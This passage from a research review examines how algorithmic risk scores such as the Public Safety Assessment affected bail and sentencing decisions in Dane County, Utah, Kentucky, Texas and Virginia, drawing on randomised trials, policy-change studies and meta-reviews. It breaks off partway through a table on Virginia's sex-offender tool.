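The judge's main choice was between cash bail and release on recognizance, which Wisconsin calls a signature bond. Wisconsin has no bail bond industry, so a defendant given cash bail must deposit the money with the court. The judge's decision does not by itself determine who is released. Some defendants pay the bail, and some with a signature bond stay in jail because another authority, such as an immigration agency, has asked the jail to hold them.

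Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the PSA's development, also helped fund the research in both places. That makes the unfavourable results from Dane County easier to trust.

### Most of the agreement was there already

An early version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of cases for each combination of decision and recommendation:

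| Judge's decision | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, as the PSA recommended | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond, although the PSA recommended cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail, although the PSA recommended a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail, as the PSA recommended | 149 | 173 |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |

The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases when the judge saw the PSA (716 of 948) and in 69.9 per cent when the judge did not (659 of 943). Seeing the PSA therefore raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect is probably between 2 and 10 points.

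More than nine-tenths of the judge's agreement with the tool would have occurred without the printout, because the judge was reaching the same answers from other information. Looking only at the cases with a printout could therefore exaggerate how much the judge relied on the tool. The online volunteers in the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues showed a rise in agreement almost the same size as the judge's.

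The total number of people given cash bail was nearly the same in both groups. The judge granted 705 signature bonds in each, and the cash bail rate was 25.2 per cent without the PSA and 25.6 per cent with it. Bail amounts were also similar, with bail set above about $1,000 in 106 cases without the PSA and 113 with it.

These totals combine two changes that largely cancelled out. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, showing it to the judge lowered the cash bail rate from 14.9 to 11.4 per cent. When it recommended cash bail, showing it raised the rate from 43.3 to 51.6 per cent. The increase is just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the decrease could easily be. The trial therefore gives stronger evidence that harsh recommendations influenced the judge than that lenient ones did.

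Without seeing the PSA, the judge disagreed with 57 per cent of its cash bail recommendations but only 15 per cent of its signature bond recommendations, so there was much more room for decisions to become harsher than more lenient. Seeing the PSA removed about 15 per cent of the disagreements over cash bail and 23 per cent of those over signature bonds, but these estimates are too imprecise to show whether the judge was more willing to follow harsh recommendations or lenient ones.

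The PSA made a difference to defendants that the overall cash bail rate didn't show. A person with a harsh recommendation was more likely to need money to get out of jail if their case number was even. The 5.6 points are a net figure, so the printout may have changed more decisions than that.

It is less clear which part of the printout had this effect, because the printout included the defendant's criminal history as well as the scores and the recommendation. Some of the PSA's influence might therefore come from the summary of the defendant's record, which a court could provide without any score. Separating the two effects would require a third group of cases in which the judge received only the summary.

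The trial also cannot show whether making the PSA advisory limited its influence. The judge was free to ignore the recommendation in every case, so there was no comparison group in which the recommendation was binding.

### Women and men

Imai and colleagues found signs that the PSA affected women and men differently. The judge gave signature bonds to 79 per cent of women without the PSA and 84 per cent with it. For men, the rate fell from 74 to 72 per cent. The judge was already more lenient towards women, and the gap grew from about 5 percentage points to 12. Imai and colleagues found no substantial effect on racial differences.

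The PSA does not use a defendant's sex, so a wider gap between women and men would have to come from differences in their records or from how the judge used the printout. But only 400 of the defendants were women, and changes of this size could easily occur by chance in groups that small. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

### Testing whether decisions improved

A score could influence judges' decisions without improving them. To find out whether the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) improved decisions, researchers have to define a good decision. They also have to deal with the selective labels problem, which is that they can't observe how people given cash bail would have behaved if released.

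The 2025 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues) treats the judge's task as sorting people by what they would do on a signature bond. The judge makes a false positive error by setting cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested for a new crime on a signature bond, and a false negative error by granting a signature bond to someone who is then arrested for one. The court's records show the false negatives but not the false positives.

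Randomisation provides a way around this. Because chance created the two groups, each should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Every such person receives either a signature bond, in which case the good outcome appears in the records, or unnecessary cash bail. If the judge releases more of them in one group, the number of unnecessary bail decisions in that group must be lower by the same amount:

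change in false positives = −(change in successful releases)

The researchers therefore never learn how many unnecessary bail decisions the judge made, but they can estimate how much the PSA changed that number.

In the first analysis by Imai and colleagues, 494 of the 943 defendants without the PSA (52.4 per cent) received a signature bond and had no new arrest during the follow-up. With the PSA, the figure was 503 of 948 (53.1 per cent), so unnecessary bail must have fallen by about 0.7 percentage points. Signature bonds followed by a new arrest fell from 22.4 to 21.3 per cent of cases. Together, the two kinds of mistake fell by about 1.7 points, but chance alone could produce a difference of seven points in either direction.

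Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and adjusted for the defendants' characteristics. They found no significant change in either kind of mistake, or in the two combined. The result was the same for men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants. In the 2024 version, they also report no significant improvement for missed court dates or violent crime.

The researchers also checked whether the judge was good at identifying which PSA recommendations to reject. If so, seeing the PSA should have led to more successful releases among people for whom it recommended cash bail. They found no clear sign of this.

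These results rule out a large improvement in the judge's accuracy but not a modest one. The PSA changed the judge's agreement with the recommendations by a net 5.6 percentage points. Even if every one of those changes had corrected a mistake, the judge's error rate would have fallen by only 5.6 points, and a simple comparison of the two groups might have missed a drop that small. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their results as an illustration of the method, since most of the trial's cases are still missing from the analysis.

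### How the tool would have done alone

The same data offer some evidence about what would happen if the PSA alone decided bail. The PSA recommended cash bail for 36 per cent of defendants, while the judge, deciding without it, set cash bail for 25 per cent. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following every recommendation would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions, with no significant difference in the share of defendants released and then arrested again.

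The researchers could not calculate the exact size of the gap. When the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge granted a signature bond, they could see whether the defendant was arrested again, and so whether the judge or the PSA was right. They could not check this in the 89 cases where the judge, deciding without the PSA, set cash bail and the PSA would have recommended a signature bond.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) compares this to evaluating software that approves loans. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

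The researchers can only consider the extremes. The judge was right about all 89 defendants if every one of them would have been arrested again, and the PSA was right about all 89 if none would have been. These cases make up 9.4 per cent of that group, so they could shift the comparison by 9.4 percentage points in either direction. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range by combining information from both groups of cases.

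Whether the PSA alone would be worse overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For new crimes, the judge was clearly preferable if one unnecessary bail decision does at least 1.78 times as much harm as one release followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better. The researchers tested ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the PSA was clearly preferable. In the 2024 version, the threshold was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime.

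The threshold for violent crime is low because only about 5 per cent of defendants were arrested for a new violent offence. Nearly every decision to impose cash bail to prevent such an offence would therefore count as a mistake.

Any strict decision-maker, including the judge, will find it hard to score well on this measure. If both kinds of mistake count equally, giving everyone a signature bond would score better than the judge's decisions unless at least half of those given cash bail would have been arrested again on a signature bond. Among people who received signature bonds without the PSA, only 30 per cent were arrested again. The people given cash bail were probably riskier, but perhaps fewer than half of them would have been arrested again. Someone who thinks a new crime is much worse than unnecessary cash bail will reasonably want more cash bail than this measure favours.

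The finding also reflects Dane County's recommendations more than the PSA's ability to rank people by risk. The county used its own framework to turn scores into recommendations. A more lenient framework would have recommended less cash bail from the same scores, which might have removed much of the PSA's disadvantage.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that it would be best to show the judge the PSA only when the defendant had fairly high scores for both missed court dates and new crime, as well as a flag for violence. This rule lowered the share of mistaken decisions by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

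In 2024 the researchers repeated the comparison with Llama 3, then a recent language model. They gave it the facts that go into the PSA and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge and chose unnecessary cash bail more often. This result is weak evidence about current models, and the comparison was uneven because the judge also had a police officer's account of the arrest and could hear from the lawyers.

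### Utah's judges and their files

The Utah trial was larger and ran in Davis, Utah, Weber and Morgan counties. Imai and colleagues report on 9,855 people, again counting only each person's first arrest in the study. The trial randomised defendants rather than cases, so a person whose judge received the PSA after one arrest would also have it in their file after any later arrest.

Judges decided from files, without a hearing. The trial left out an unknown number of people with criminal records from other states, because Utah's software could not read some of those records.

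The figures below are shares of all cases in each group. The last figure in each column is 100% minus the other three.

| Judge's decision | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Release on recognizance, as the PSA recommended | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Release on recognizance, although the PSA did not recommend it | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Cash bail, although the PSA recommended release on recognizance | 52.7% | 46.1% |
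| Cash bail, where the PSA did not recommend release on recognizance | 29.0% | 30.3% |

In Utah, showing judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) raised their agreement with its recommendations from 42.3 to 48.3 per cent, a similar increase to the one in Dane County. Even with the PSA, they rejected its advice more often than they followed it. More than half of all defendants whose judges did not see the PSA received cash bail although the tool would have recommended release.

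Unlike in Dane County, the overall release rate changed, with release on recognizance rising from 18.3 to 23.6 per cent of cases. That increase is far too large to be due to chance in a trial of this size. Nearly all of it came from people whom the PSA recommended for release. Judges released 20 per cent of them without the PSA and 28 per cent with it. Among the others, release rose only from 15 to 16 per cent, which may be due to chance.

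The PSA recommended release for about 66 per cent of people in the group whose judges did not see it and 64 per cent in the group whose judges did. Utah's judges agreed with the PSA much more often when it did not recommend release, so this difference between the groups inflates the rise in agreement. Holding the mix of recommendations constant reduces the rise from 6 percentage points to just under 5. The same adjustment reduces the rise in Dane County from 5.6 points to 5.2.

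### Did Utah's extra releases lead to more crime?

Imai and colleagues also report how many people in each category were arrested for a new crime within two years:

| Judge's decision | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Release on recognizance, as the PSA recommended | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| Release on recognizance, although the PSA did not recommend it | 17.4% | 15.9% |
| Cash bail, although the PSA recommended release on recognizance | 14.0% | 14.8% |
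| Cash bail, where the PSA did not recommend release on recognizance | 23.1% | 23.9% |

Without the PSA, people given cash bail against its advice were arrested more often (14.0 per cent) than people released in line with it (9.8 per cent). The judges may have noticed a danger that the tool missed, but cash bail can itself affect later behaviour, for example if a defendant loses a job while in jail. People also cannot commit new crimes in the community while they are locked up. The table cannot separate these explanations, so these rows are not a clear test of the judges.

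It is safer to compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other, because people were assigned to the groups at random. Combining the rows gives a rearrest rate of about 16.3 per cent without the PSA and 17.1 per cent with it. That difference of 0.8 percentage points could be due to chance, and the group whose judges saw the PSA also contained slightly more people rated unsuitable for release by the tool. With the PSA, Utah's judges therefore released about five more people in every hundred without a clear increase in new arrests, although a rise of one or two percentage points cannot be ruled out.

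Imai and colleagues do not reach a single verdict on whether the PSA improved these decisions. They argue that a risk score answers only half of the judge's question, because it estimates what a person will do if released but not whether cash bail would change it. They divide defendants into four types:

- people who would not be arrested again under either decision;
- people who would be arrested again only if released without cash bail;
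- people who would be arrested again only if given cash bail;
- people who would be arrested again under either decision.

Cash bail prevents a crime only for the second type and causes one for the third. Two people with the same risk of a new arrest on release could therefore call for different decisions. The researchers propose a "triage score" that would account for both possible outcomes, but they have not built one for any court.

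The researchers then compared decisions made with and without the PSA under many assumptions about how harmful cash bail and new crime are. When they assumed cash bail was more harmful, decisions made with the PSA were better under more of the other assumptions, because the PSA made Utah's judges more lenient. Under some assumptions, the evidence favoured neither set of decisions.

Some of these estimates rest on the strong assumption that the researchers saw every fact that affected both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. This is more plausible in Utah than in most courts, because there was no hearing and the researchers obtained the files, including the officers' written statements. They used a language model to convert the statements into data. The finding that judges released more people does not require this assumption, because it is based on random assignment.

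### The same tool in a lenient court and a strict one

The PSA's recommendations were about as lenient in Utah as in Dane County. It recommended against release on recognizance for about 35 per cent of people in Utah and recommended cash bail for 36 per cent in Dane County. The main difference was in the judges' decisions without the PSA, when they set cash bail for about 82 per cent of people in Utah and 25 per cent in Dane County.

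In Dane County, the PSA was sometimes stricter than the judge, so when judges moved towards its recommendations, some people were given cash bail who otherwise would not have been. Judges also became more lenient, by a smaller amount, with the larger group recommended for a signature bond, and the two changes roughly balanced. In Utah, the PSA was far more lenient than the judges, so following it more closely led to more releases.

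There was also little room for change in the opposite direction. Without seeing the PSA, Dane County's judge already gave signature bonds to 85 per cent of the people the PSA recommended for them. Utah's judges already gave cash bail to 85 per cent of the people the PSA did not recommend for release.

Both courts' responses therefore fit the same pattern, in which judges moved slightly from their existing practice towards the recommendation. If that pattern holds elsewhere, whether the PSA makes a court harsher or more lenient depends on how harsh the court already is and how the local framework converts scores into recommendations.

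Two places are not enough to establish the pattern. Dane County's judge held hearings and Utah's judges did not, and the populations and local recommendations also differed. The PSA's effect on agreement was about the same in both places, although one might have expected a larger effect in Utah, where the judges did not hear from lawyers.

### One judge in both groups

Raji and Liu (2025) say in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that the greatest weakness of the Dane County trial is that only one judge took part. The 1,891 cases make the estimate for that judge fairly precise, but more cases would not show how other judges respond. Judges in the RAND study varied widely in how often they followed release recommendations, and a judge at either extreme might have produced a very different result in Dane County. The standard error of 2.0 points does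 not account for this variation between judges.

Raji and Liu's main objection is that the same judge decided cases with and without the PSA. Both trials rely on the assumption that giving a judge the PSA in one case doesn't affect the judge's decisions in others. Raji and Liu doubt this because people like to be consistent. A judge who receives a score in only half of the cases might ignore it to treat everyone alike, or might notice which kinds of defendant tend to get high scores and apply that lesson in cases without one.

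Either habit would make the PSA look less influential than it would be if the judge saw it in every case. In the first, the judge pays less attention to the PSA because it is often missing. In the second, the PSA also affects decisions in the comparison group, so comparing the groups misses part of its effect. The 5.6 points in Dane County could therefore be too low.

Imai and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They counted only first arrests, which removed cases in which the judge might remember a score from the same person's earlier hearing. They also tested whether the PSA's presence in earlier cases affected later decisions and report evidence that it did not, which makes a strong carry-over between cases unlikely. Slow learning is harder to rule out, because a judge who gradually learned to rank defendants as the PSA does would apply that ranking in odd- and even-numbered cases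 alike.

Raji and Liu describe three ways in which the design of a trial could change how judges respond:

| What changes the judge's response | Expected effect | What the researchers control |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The judge follows the tool more after seeing it in a larger share of cases | The share of cases with a score |
| Limited capacity | The judge follows the tool less after seeing many high-risk predictions | The share of cases with a score, and the cut-off for high risk |
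| Loss of trust | The judge follows the tool less after seeing it make mistakes | The share of cases with a score, and the tool's accuracy |

In the simplest version of the exposure model, the judge follows the tool only if

cases with a score so far / all cases so far > *τ*

where *τ* is a threshold between 0 and 1. If a judge's threshold is 0.6, a trial that provides scores in half of all cases will find almost no influence. If the court then provides scores in every case, the same judge will start following them. The trial would have measured the judge's response accurately and still given the court the wrong forecast.

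Under the other two models, the trials could instead overstate the PSA's influence in everyday use. A court that showed the PSA in every case would show the judge twice as many high-risk predictions and give the judge more chances to see it fail, and either could make the judge less responsive to it.

Raji and Liu used the Dane County data to simulate how changes to a trial's design could alter its results. Their simulations show what would happen if judges behaved as the models assume, but not that Dane County's judge did. They are a good reason to treat the Dane County trial's estimate as specific to a court where the judge sees the PSA in half of cases. They do not show how much, or in which direction, the estimate would be wrong for a court where the judge sees it in every case.

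In Utah's trial, judges also decided some cases with the PSA and others without it. Each defendant stayed permanently in one group, but this did not stop judges from learning about the tool.

A better design would also randomise the judges. Some would see the PSA in every case, some in none and others in various proportions. Comparing them would show whether judges respond differently to the score depending on how often they see it, and judges who never saw it could not carry its influence over from one case to another. Such a trial would need many judges, because they already differ so much in how often they set cash bail, and a court would have to agree to assign the tool to its judges at random.

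## What changed when bail courts adopted scores

After a 2011 law recommended release without money bail for most defendants, Kentucky judges granted it much more often. The state already scored defendants, so the recommendation was the main change. Bail decisions became slightly more lenient when a Texas county adopted scores, and barely changed when a county in the Southeast did.

Studies of policy changes are worse than randomised trials at ruling out other causes, because something else may have changed at the same time. But they show what happens when a whole court or state adopts a tool, while the trials in Wisconsin and Utah gave judges scores for only some defendants.

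### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky judges usually make the first bail decision by telephone. A pretrial officer interviews the arrested person, calculates a risk score and calls a judge within 24 hours of booking. The judge decides in a few minutes, without seeing the defendant.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) covers the period from March 2011 to June 2013, when officers used a list of twelve yes-or-no questions. A pending case added seven points, far more than any other answer, while a previous felony conviction added one. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer told the judge the risk level but not the point total.

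Before June 2011, the officer and the judge did not have to discuss the risk level. House Bill 463, which Kentucky passed after a sharp rise in its incarcerated population, required judges to consider the risk level. The law also recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for people at high risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

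Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so defendants who cannot afford bail have no company to post it for them. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which the man could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

The new recommendation was much more lenient than judges had been. About 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had granted release without money bail in only 32 per cent. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4, instead of below 14. The cut-off was a policy choice, as are the grids that local committees draw up for the PSA.

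### People just below and just above the cut-off

Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk defendants, who began to receive a recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who did not. The study covered about 131,000 cases and left out offences for which the same law called for citations instead of arrests. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose from 31 per cent by about 15 percentage points, while the share for high-risk defendants barely changed.

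Albright then concentrated on people close to the cut-off. Someone who scores 13 is nearly as risky as someone who scores 14, but after the law only the first had a recommendation for release. The two also differed in other ways. The officer described one as moderate risk and the other as high risk, and previous felony convictions were more common just above the line. Since these differences existed before the law as well, Albright measured how much the gap in release without money bail grew. The figures are in percentage points:

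| Boundary | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high risk | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low and moderate risk | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The 6.2 points may slightly overstate the effect of the recommendation, because the law also made judges consider the risk level, and some may have been reacting to the word "moderate" or "high" for the first time. People on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk received the same recommendation, so the gap between them, in the second row of the table, reflects only the label. That gap was 7.9 points before the law, 80 per cent of the 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80 per cent of cases.

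The other 20 per cent of cases gives the correction:

effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.20 × *L*

where *L* is the effect, in percentage points, of the label "moderate" instead of "high". The 6.5-point gap before the law limits *L* to between 0 and 8.1, so the recommendation raised release without money bail by between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16 per cent of people who scored 14 were released this way, so the increase for people near the cut-off was about 30 to 40 per cent.

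That figure is from the April 2025 version of the paper. An earlier draft of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) put it at almost 50 per cent, and McKay's article, based on a September 2024 draft, gives 50 per cent.

The range from 4.6 to 6.2 understates the uncertainty. It accounts for doubt about the label but not for random variation, and Albright had less than three months of decisions from before the law. The 80 per cent estimate also assumes that judges had used the risk level equally often at both boundaries.

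In another test, which avoids these calculations, Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanours who scored zero because they had none of the listed risk factors. A judge would learn almost nothing from hearing that such a person was low risk. Yet the share released without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent. The recommendation therefore seems to have changed decisions even when the prediction added almost no information.

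### Blame and other explanations

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge. The public sees only a judge's lenient mistakes, but a judge who followed the law's recommendation can blame the legislature if a release goes wrong.

In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail if

*m* × *p* > *d* × *q*

where *p* is the chance that the defendant will miss court or be rearrested if released without money bail, and *m* is what that would cost the judge in reputation. On the other side, *q* is the chance that money bail would keep the defendant in jail, and *d* is what jailing the defendant would cost the judge.

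If *d* × *q* is 1 and *m* is 10, the judge sets money bail for anyone with a risk above 10 per cent. If the recommendation halves *m* to 5, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. A defendant with a 15 per cent risk now goes home without paying, although the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

Albright supports this with anecdotes. Judges in New York City reportedly said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal over a low bail for a man who later committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not fit his risk assessment. The Milwaukee case suggests that advice can also have the opposite effect, making leniency riskier for an official when a score is high.

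The Kentucky figures fit this explanation, but they also fit others. One is that judges learned something about risk from the recommendation. The label "moderate" means riskier than "low", but it doesn't show how many such people miss court or commit crimes. A judge who learned that the state wanted most moderate-risk defendants released might have concluded that they were safer than the label suggested. Albright's model assumes that judges did not reason this way. This alternative is less convincing for people with a score of zero and a minor charge, because judges presumably already considered them safe.

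Judges may also have followed the recommendation because it was easier than overriding it. An override took only a few words, but in a call lasting a few minutes, even that could make release the easier choice. Other judges may have felt that the legislature was entitled to set bail policy and followed its advice without thinking about blame.

Albright's data cannot separate these motives. The motives matter for other courts because a recommendation from a committee of local officials would give judges less political protection than a state law, and judges might respect it less. The 30 to 40 per cent increase is good evidence that recommendations can influence judges, but it does not reliably predict the effect in a court whose recommendations have less authority.

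Albright also cites a 2012 study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which examined mistakes in calculating the recommended sentence. Recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low still affected the sentences judges imposed.

### A wider gap between Black and white defendants

Albright reported the law's effect on racial gaps in a 2024 draft, but the April 2025 version does not include those results. Before the law, about 30 per cent of Black defendants and 31 per cent of white defendants at low or moderate risk were released without money bail. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The increase was also larger for white defendants when Albright compared people with identical scores.

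Albright calculated that even if judges had followed every recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to be released without money bail, because more Black defendants scored 14 or above. The actual gap after the law was 9.3 points.

The law affected Black and white defendants differently mostly because judges with a larger share of Black defendants responded to it less. When Albright accounted for each judge's response, the difference between Black and white defendants shrank by three-quarters, and chance could explain the rest. For every additional 10 percentage points in the share of a judge's defendants who were Black, the judge's response to the recommendation was about 4 points smaller.

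Kentucky's racial makeup varies by county. In more than half of its counties, fewer than 5 per cent of defendants were Black, while in a few, more than 30 per cent were. A law that imposed the same requirements on every judge could therefore widen the statewide gap even if no judge treated Black and white defendants differently.

Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have expected the recommendation to give them less political protection, but the evidence for this is thin. The link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants remained about as strong after Albright accounted for the judge's experience, local crime rates and several other factors. It was no longer statistically significant, though, once the analysis included whether the county was rural. Some of the pattern may therefore reflect a difference between urban and rural courts that has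 little to do with race.

### Release, missed court dates and new arrests

Defendants can remain in jail even after a more lenient bail decision. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examined the same Kentucky law and found a large change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in the share of defendants released before trial.

Two features of Kentucky's system may help explain the difference. Some people who no longer had to pay bail would have found the money anyway, so the law saved them that cost but did not change whether they were released. Judges could also reconsider bail for anyone who had not paid it within 24 hours, so some defendants who got an unfavorable first decision would have been released after the second.

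Stevenson also found that missed court dates and new arrests before trial increased. Kentucky's results did not match advocates' claim that risk assessment could greatly reduce incarceration without harming public safety. But these increases could have occurred even if the tool ranked defendants accurately, because the legislature had chosen a lenient cut-off, and releasing more people gives more of them the chance to miss a hearing or commit a crime.

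The changes in bail setting faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Albright's explanation, because the recommendation stayed in place and judges could still have blamed the legislature. Perhaps they found after a few bad outcomes that the recommendation protected them less than they had hoped. They may also have paid close attention to the law when it was new and less attention later. Albright's estimate is an average over the law's first two years, not an estimate of a permanent effect.

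Stevenson found that adopting scores had no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention after accounting for different trends across the state's regions. This agrees with Albright's finding that most of the racial difference came from differences between judges, who generally stay in the same county. The statewide gap in bail decisions remains, because Black defendants were more likely to live where judges had changed their decisions less.

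Kentucky has also tried taking the release decision away from judges, which meant their habits could not affect it. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail. The programme cut the total hours they spent in detention by 43 per cent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and new arrests by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. These people faced less serious charges than many of those covered by the 2011 law, so the results are not directly comparable.

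### A sudden start in Texas

On 14 January 2013, pretrial officers in Travis County, Texas, which has more than 1.2 million people, began scoring more than three-quarters of the people booked into the county jail. Before then, the county had no research-based score. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) compares people booked shortly before and after the change. The county had not publicised the date, so probably no one timed an arrest around it.

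The county used a tool developed in Ohio that considers age, missed court dates, previous time in jail, employment, housing and drug abuse. Officers often added a recommendation to release or detain the defendant, and passed it to the judge if it favoured release. As in Kentucky, judges therefore received advice to be lenient.

Sloan and colleagues found that release without a financial bond rose by 4.5 to 7.5 per cent and detention for more than two days fell by 7 to 10 per cent. Poor defendants accounted for most of the change, as expected if judges were replacing cash bail that richer people could have paid. Arrests for violent crime before trial did not rise meaningfully. Arrests for non-violent crime may have risen slightly, but that increase did not appear in every version of the analysis.

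These figures probably understate the effect on people whom officers scored, because the comparison includes everyone booked after the change, nearly a quarter of whom had no score. If the policy affected only people with a score, its effect on them was about a third larger than the average effect.

Judges in Travis County began receiving scores and recommendations at the same time, so Sloan and colleagues, unlike Albright, could not tell which of them mattered. Their comparison also measures the change around one date in January, so it would not detect whether judges later returned to old habits, as they did in Kentucky. The bond type was missing for about 11 per cent of defendants, although county staff attributed this to recording oversights.

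### A county where little changed

Copp and colleagues found that adopting a risk assessment tool in a large southeastern county did little to shorten detention or increase release without money bail. They attribute this largely to judges, who often set harsher terms than the tool recommended. Those terms often included a financial condition, particularly for Black and Latino defendants.

Racial inequality arose differently here than in Kentucky, where most of the gap came from differences between judges. Copp and colleagues describe how judges departed from the recommendations, but these departures do not prove bias, since Black and Latino defendants may have differed from white defendants in ways the data did not capture.

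Researchers also found that judges' use of discretion was linked to higher rates of failure before trial. The link alone does not show whether harsh terms made some defendants more likely to fail or judges imposed those terms on defendants who were already more likely to fail.

Copp and colleagues argue that a community should agree on what it expects from judges before it adopts a tool, including when a financial condition is justified. Kentucky's legislature had done part of this by writing its preference into law. That may be one reason the first response was so much larger there, but the two places differ in many other ways, so we can't establish this by comparing them.

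### Reviews that combine the studies

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. They base this on their reading of the research as a whole and did not calculate an average. In discussing how judges respond to scores, they emphasize the Dane County trial, which they describe as a null result, and do not discuss the Kentucky studies.

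In the Dane County trial, seeing the PSA had no detectable effect on how often the judge made mistakes, but it did lead the judge to agree with the recommendations more often. The trial is therefore better evidence that the scores did little to improve decisions than that they did little to change them.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report two earlier reviews. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 observational studies and found that the odds of incarceration were 37 per cent lower with a risk tool (an odds ratio of 0.63). The odds are the number of people a court locks up divided by the number it does not. A court that would have locked up 50 people in every 100 would therefore lock up about 39, and one that would have locked up 20 would lock up about 14.

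With this reduction, a court that locks up half its defendants would lock up 11 fewer of every 100 defendants. That would be a large change, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the reduction small. A better reason for caution is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall evidence as weak. Reoffending fell modestly, with an odds ratio of 0.85, whereas Stevenson found that new arrests increased in Kentucky.

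The second review, by Lawson and colleagues (2024), covered 21 articles and found little evidence that risk tools affected racial groups differently. Like the first review, it noted a shortage of good studies, so this result may reflect the limits of the research more than the effects of the tools.

Even a precise average would be of little use for predicting a tool's effect in a particular court, because it would combine places where the recommendations were more lenient than the judges with places where they were stricter. If adopting a tool raised the release rate by 10 percentage points in one county and lowered it by 10 points in another of the same size, the average effect would be zero. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out within one court, as they largely did in Dane County.

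A small average change can also come from a large effect on a minority of cases. In many bail hearings, the charge and the criminal record leave little doubt about what the judge will do. If 800 of every 1,000 cases are that clear, and scores lead to 30 more releases among the other 200, the release rate rises by 3 percentage points overall and by 15 points among the close cases.

Courts varied widely around Kentucky's average of 15 points. Albright's 2024 estimates imply that a judge whose defendants were 35 per cent Black responded about 12 points less to the recommendation than a judge whose defendants were 5 per cent Black. Two people with the same score and recommendation could therefore benefit very differently from the law, depending on the county where police arrested them.

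## What happened when Virginia scored felony defendants

Virginia introduced risk scores into felony sentencing in 2001 and 2002 to keep low-risk drug and property offenders out of prison and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. The drug and property scores led courts to give shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. But courts incarcerated as large a share of eligible defendants as before, and reoffending did not fall.

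### Two tools with opposite purposes

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report*, the legislature also asked the new commission whether a risk tool could identify the lowest-risk 25 per cent of drug and property offenders bound for incarceration, so that courts could punish them in some other way. After a pilot, the commission introduced its nonviolent-offender tool statewide in July 2002.

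The tool covers people convicted of a drug, larceny or fraud felony for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. It excludes anyone with a current or past conviction for a violent felony, anyone who distributed an ounce or more of cocaine, and anyone facing a mandatory minimum term. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points on a worksheet. In the original version, the points depended on the offence, age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more prior adult incarcerations added nine.

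The commission set the cut-off so that about a quarter of defendants would score below it. For those who do, the preparer ticks a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet, just below the guideline sentence. The score is further back in the worksheets, with no estimate of the chance of reoffending. The recommendation is probation or a shorter term in jail for defendants facing prison (more than 12 months), and a sentence without incarceration for those facing jail.

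Virginia's guidelines are voluntary, but a judge who departs from them must give a written reason. When the box is ticked, both diversion and the ordinary sentence comply with the guidelines, so the judge need not explain either. When it isn't ticked, a judge who diverts the defendant must explain why. A judge can therefore easily ignore the tick, but it makes leniency easier for one who already favours it. Compliance may matter to judges because the legislature decides every eight years whether to reappoint them and, since 2009, has formally considered how often they follow the guidelines.

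The sex-offender tool, introduced in July 2001, works in the opposite direction. It predicts arrests for a new sex offence or another crime against a person, and a high score raises the top of the guideline range:

| Score | Change to the top of the range | Example, if the top is normally 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 28 | None | 10 years |
| 28 to 33 | Up 50% | 15 years |
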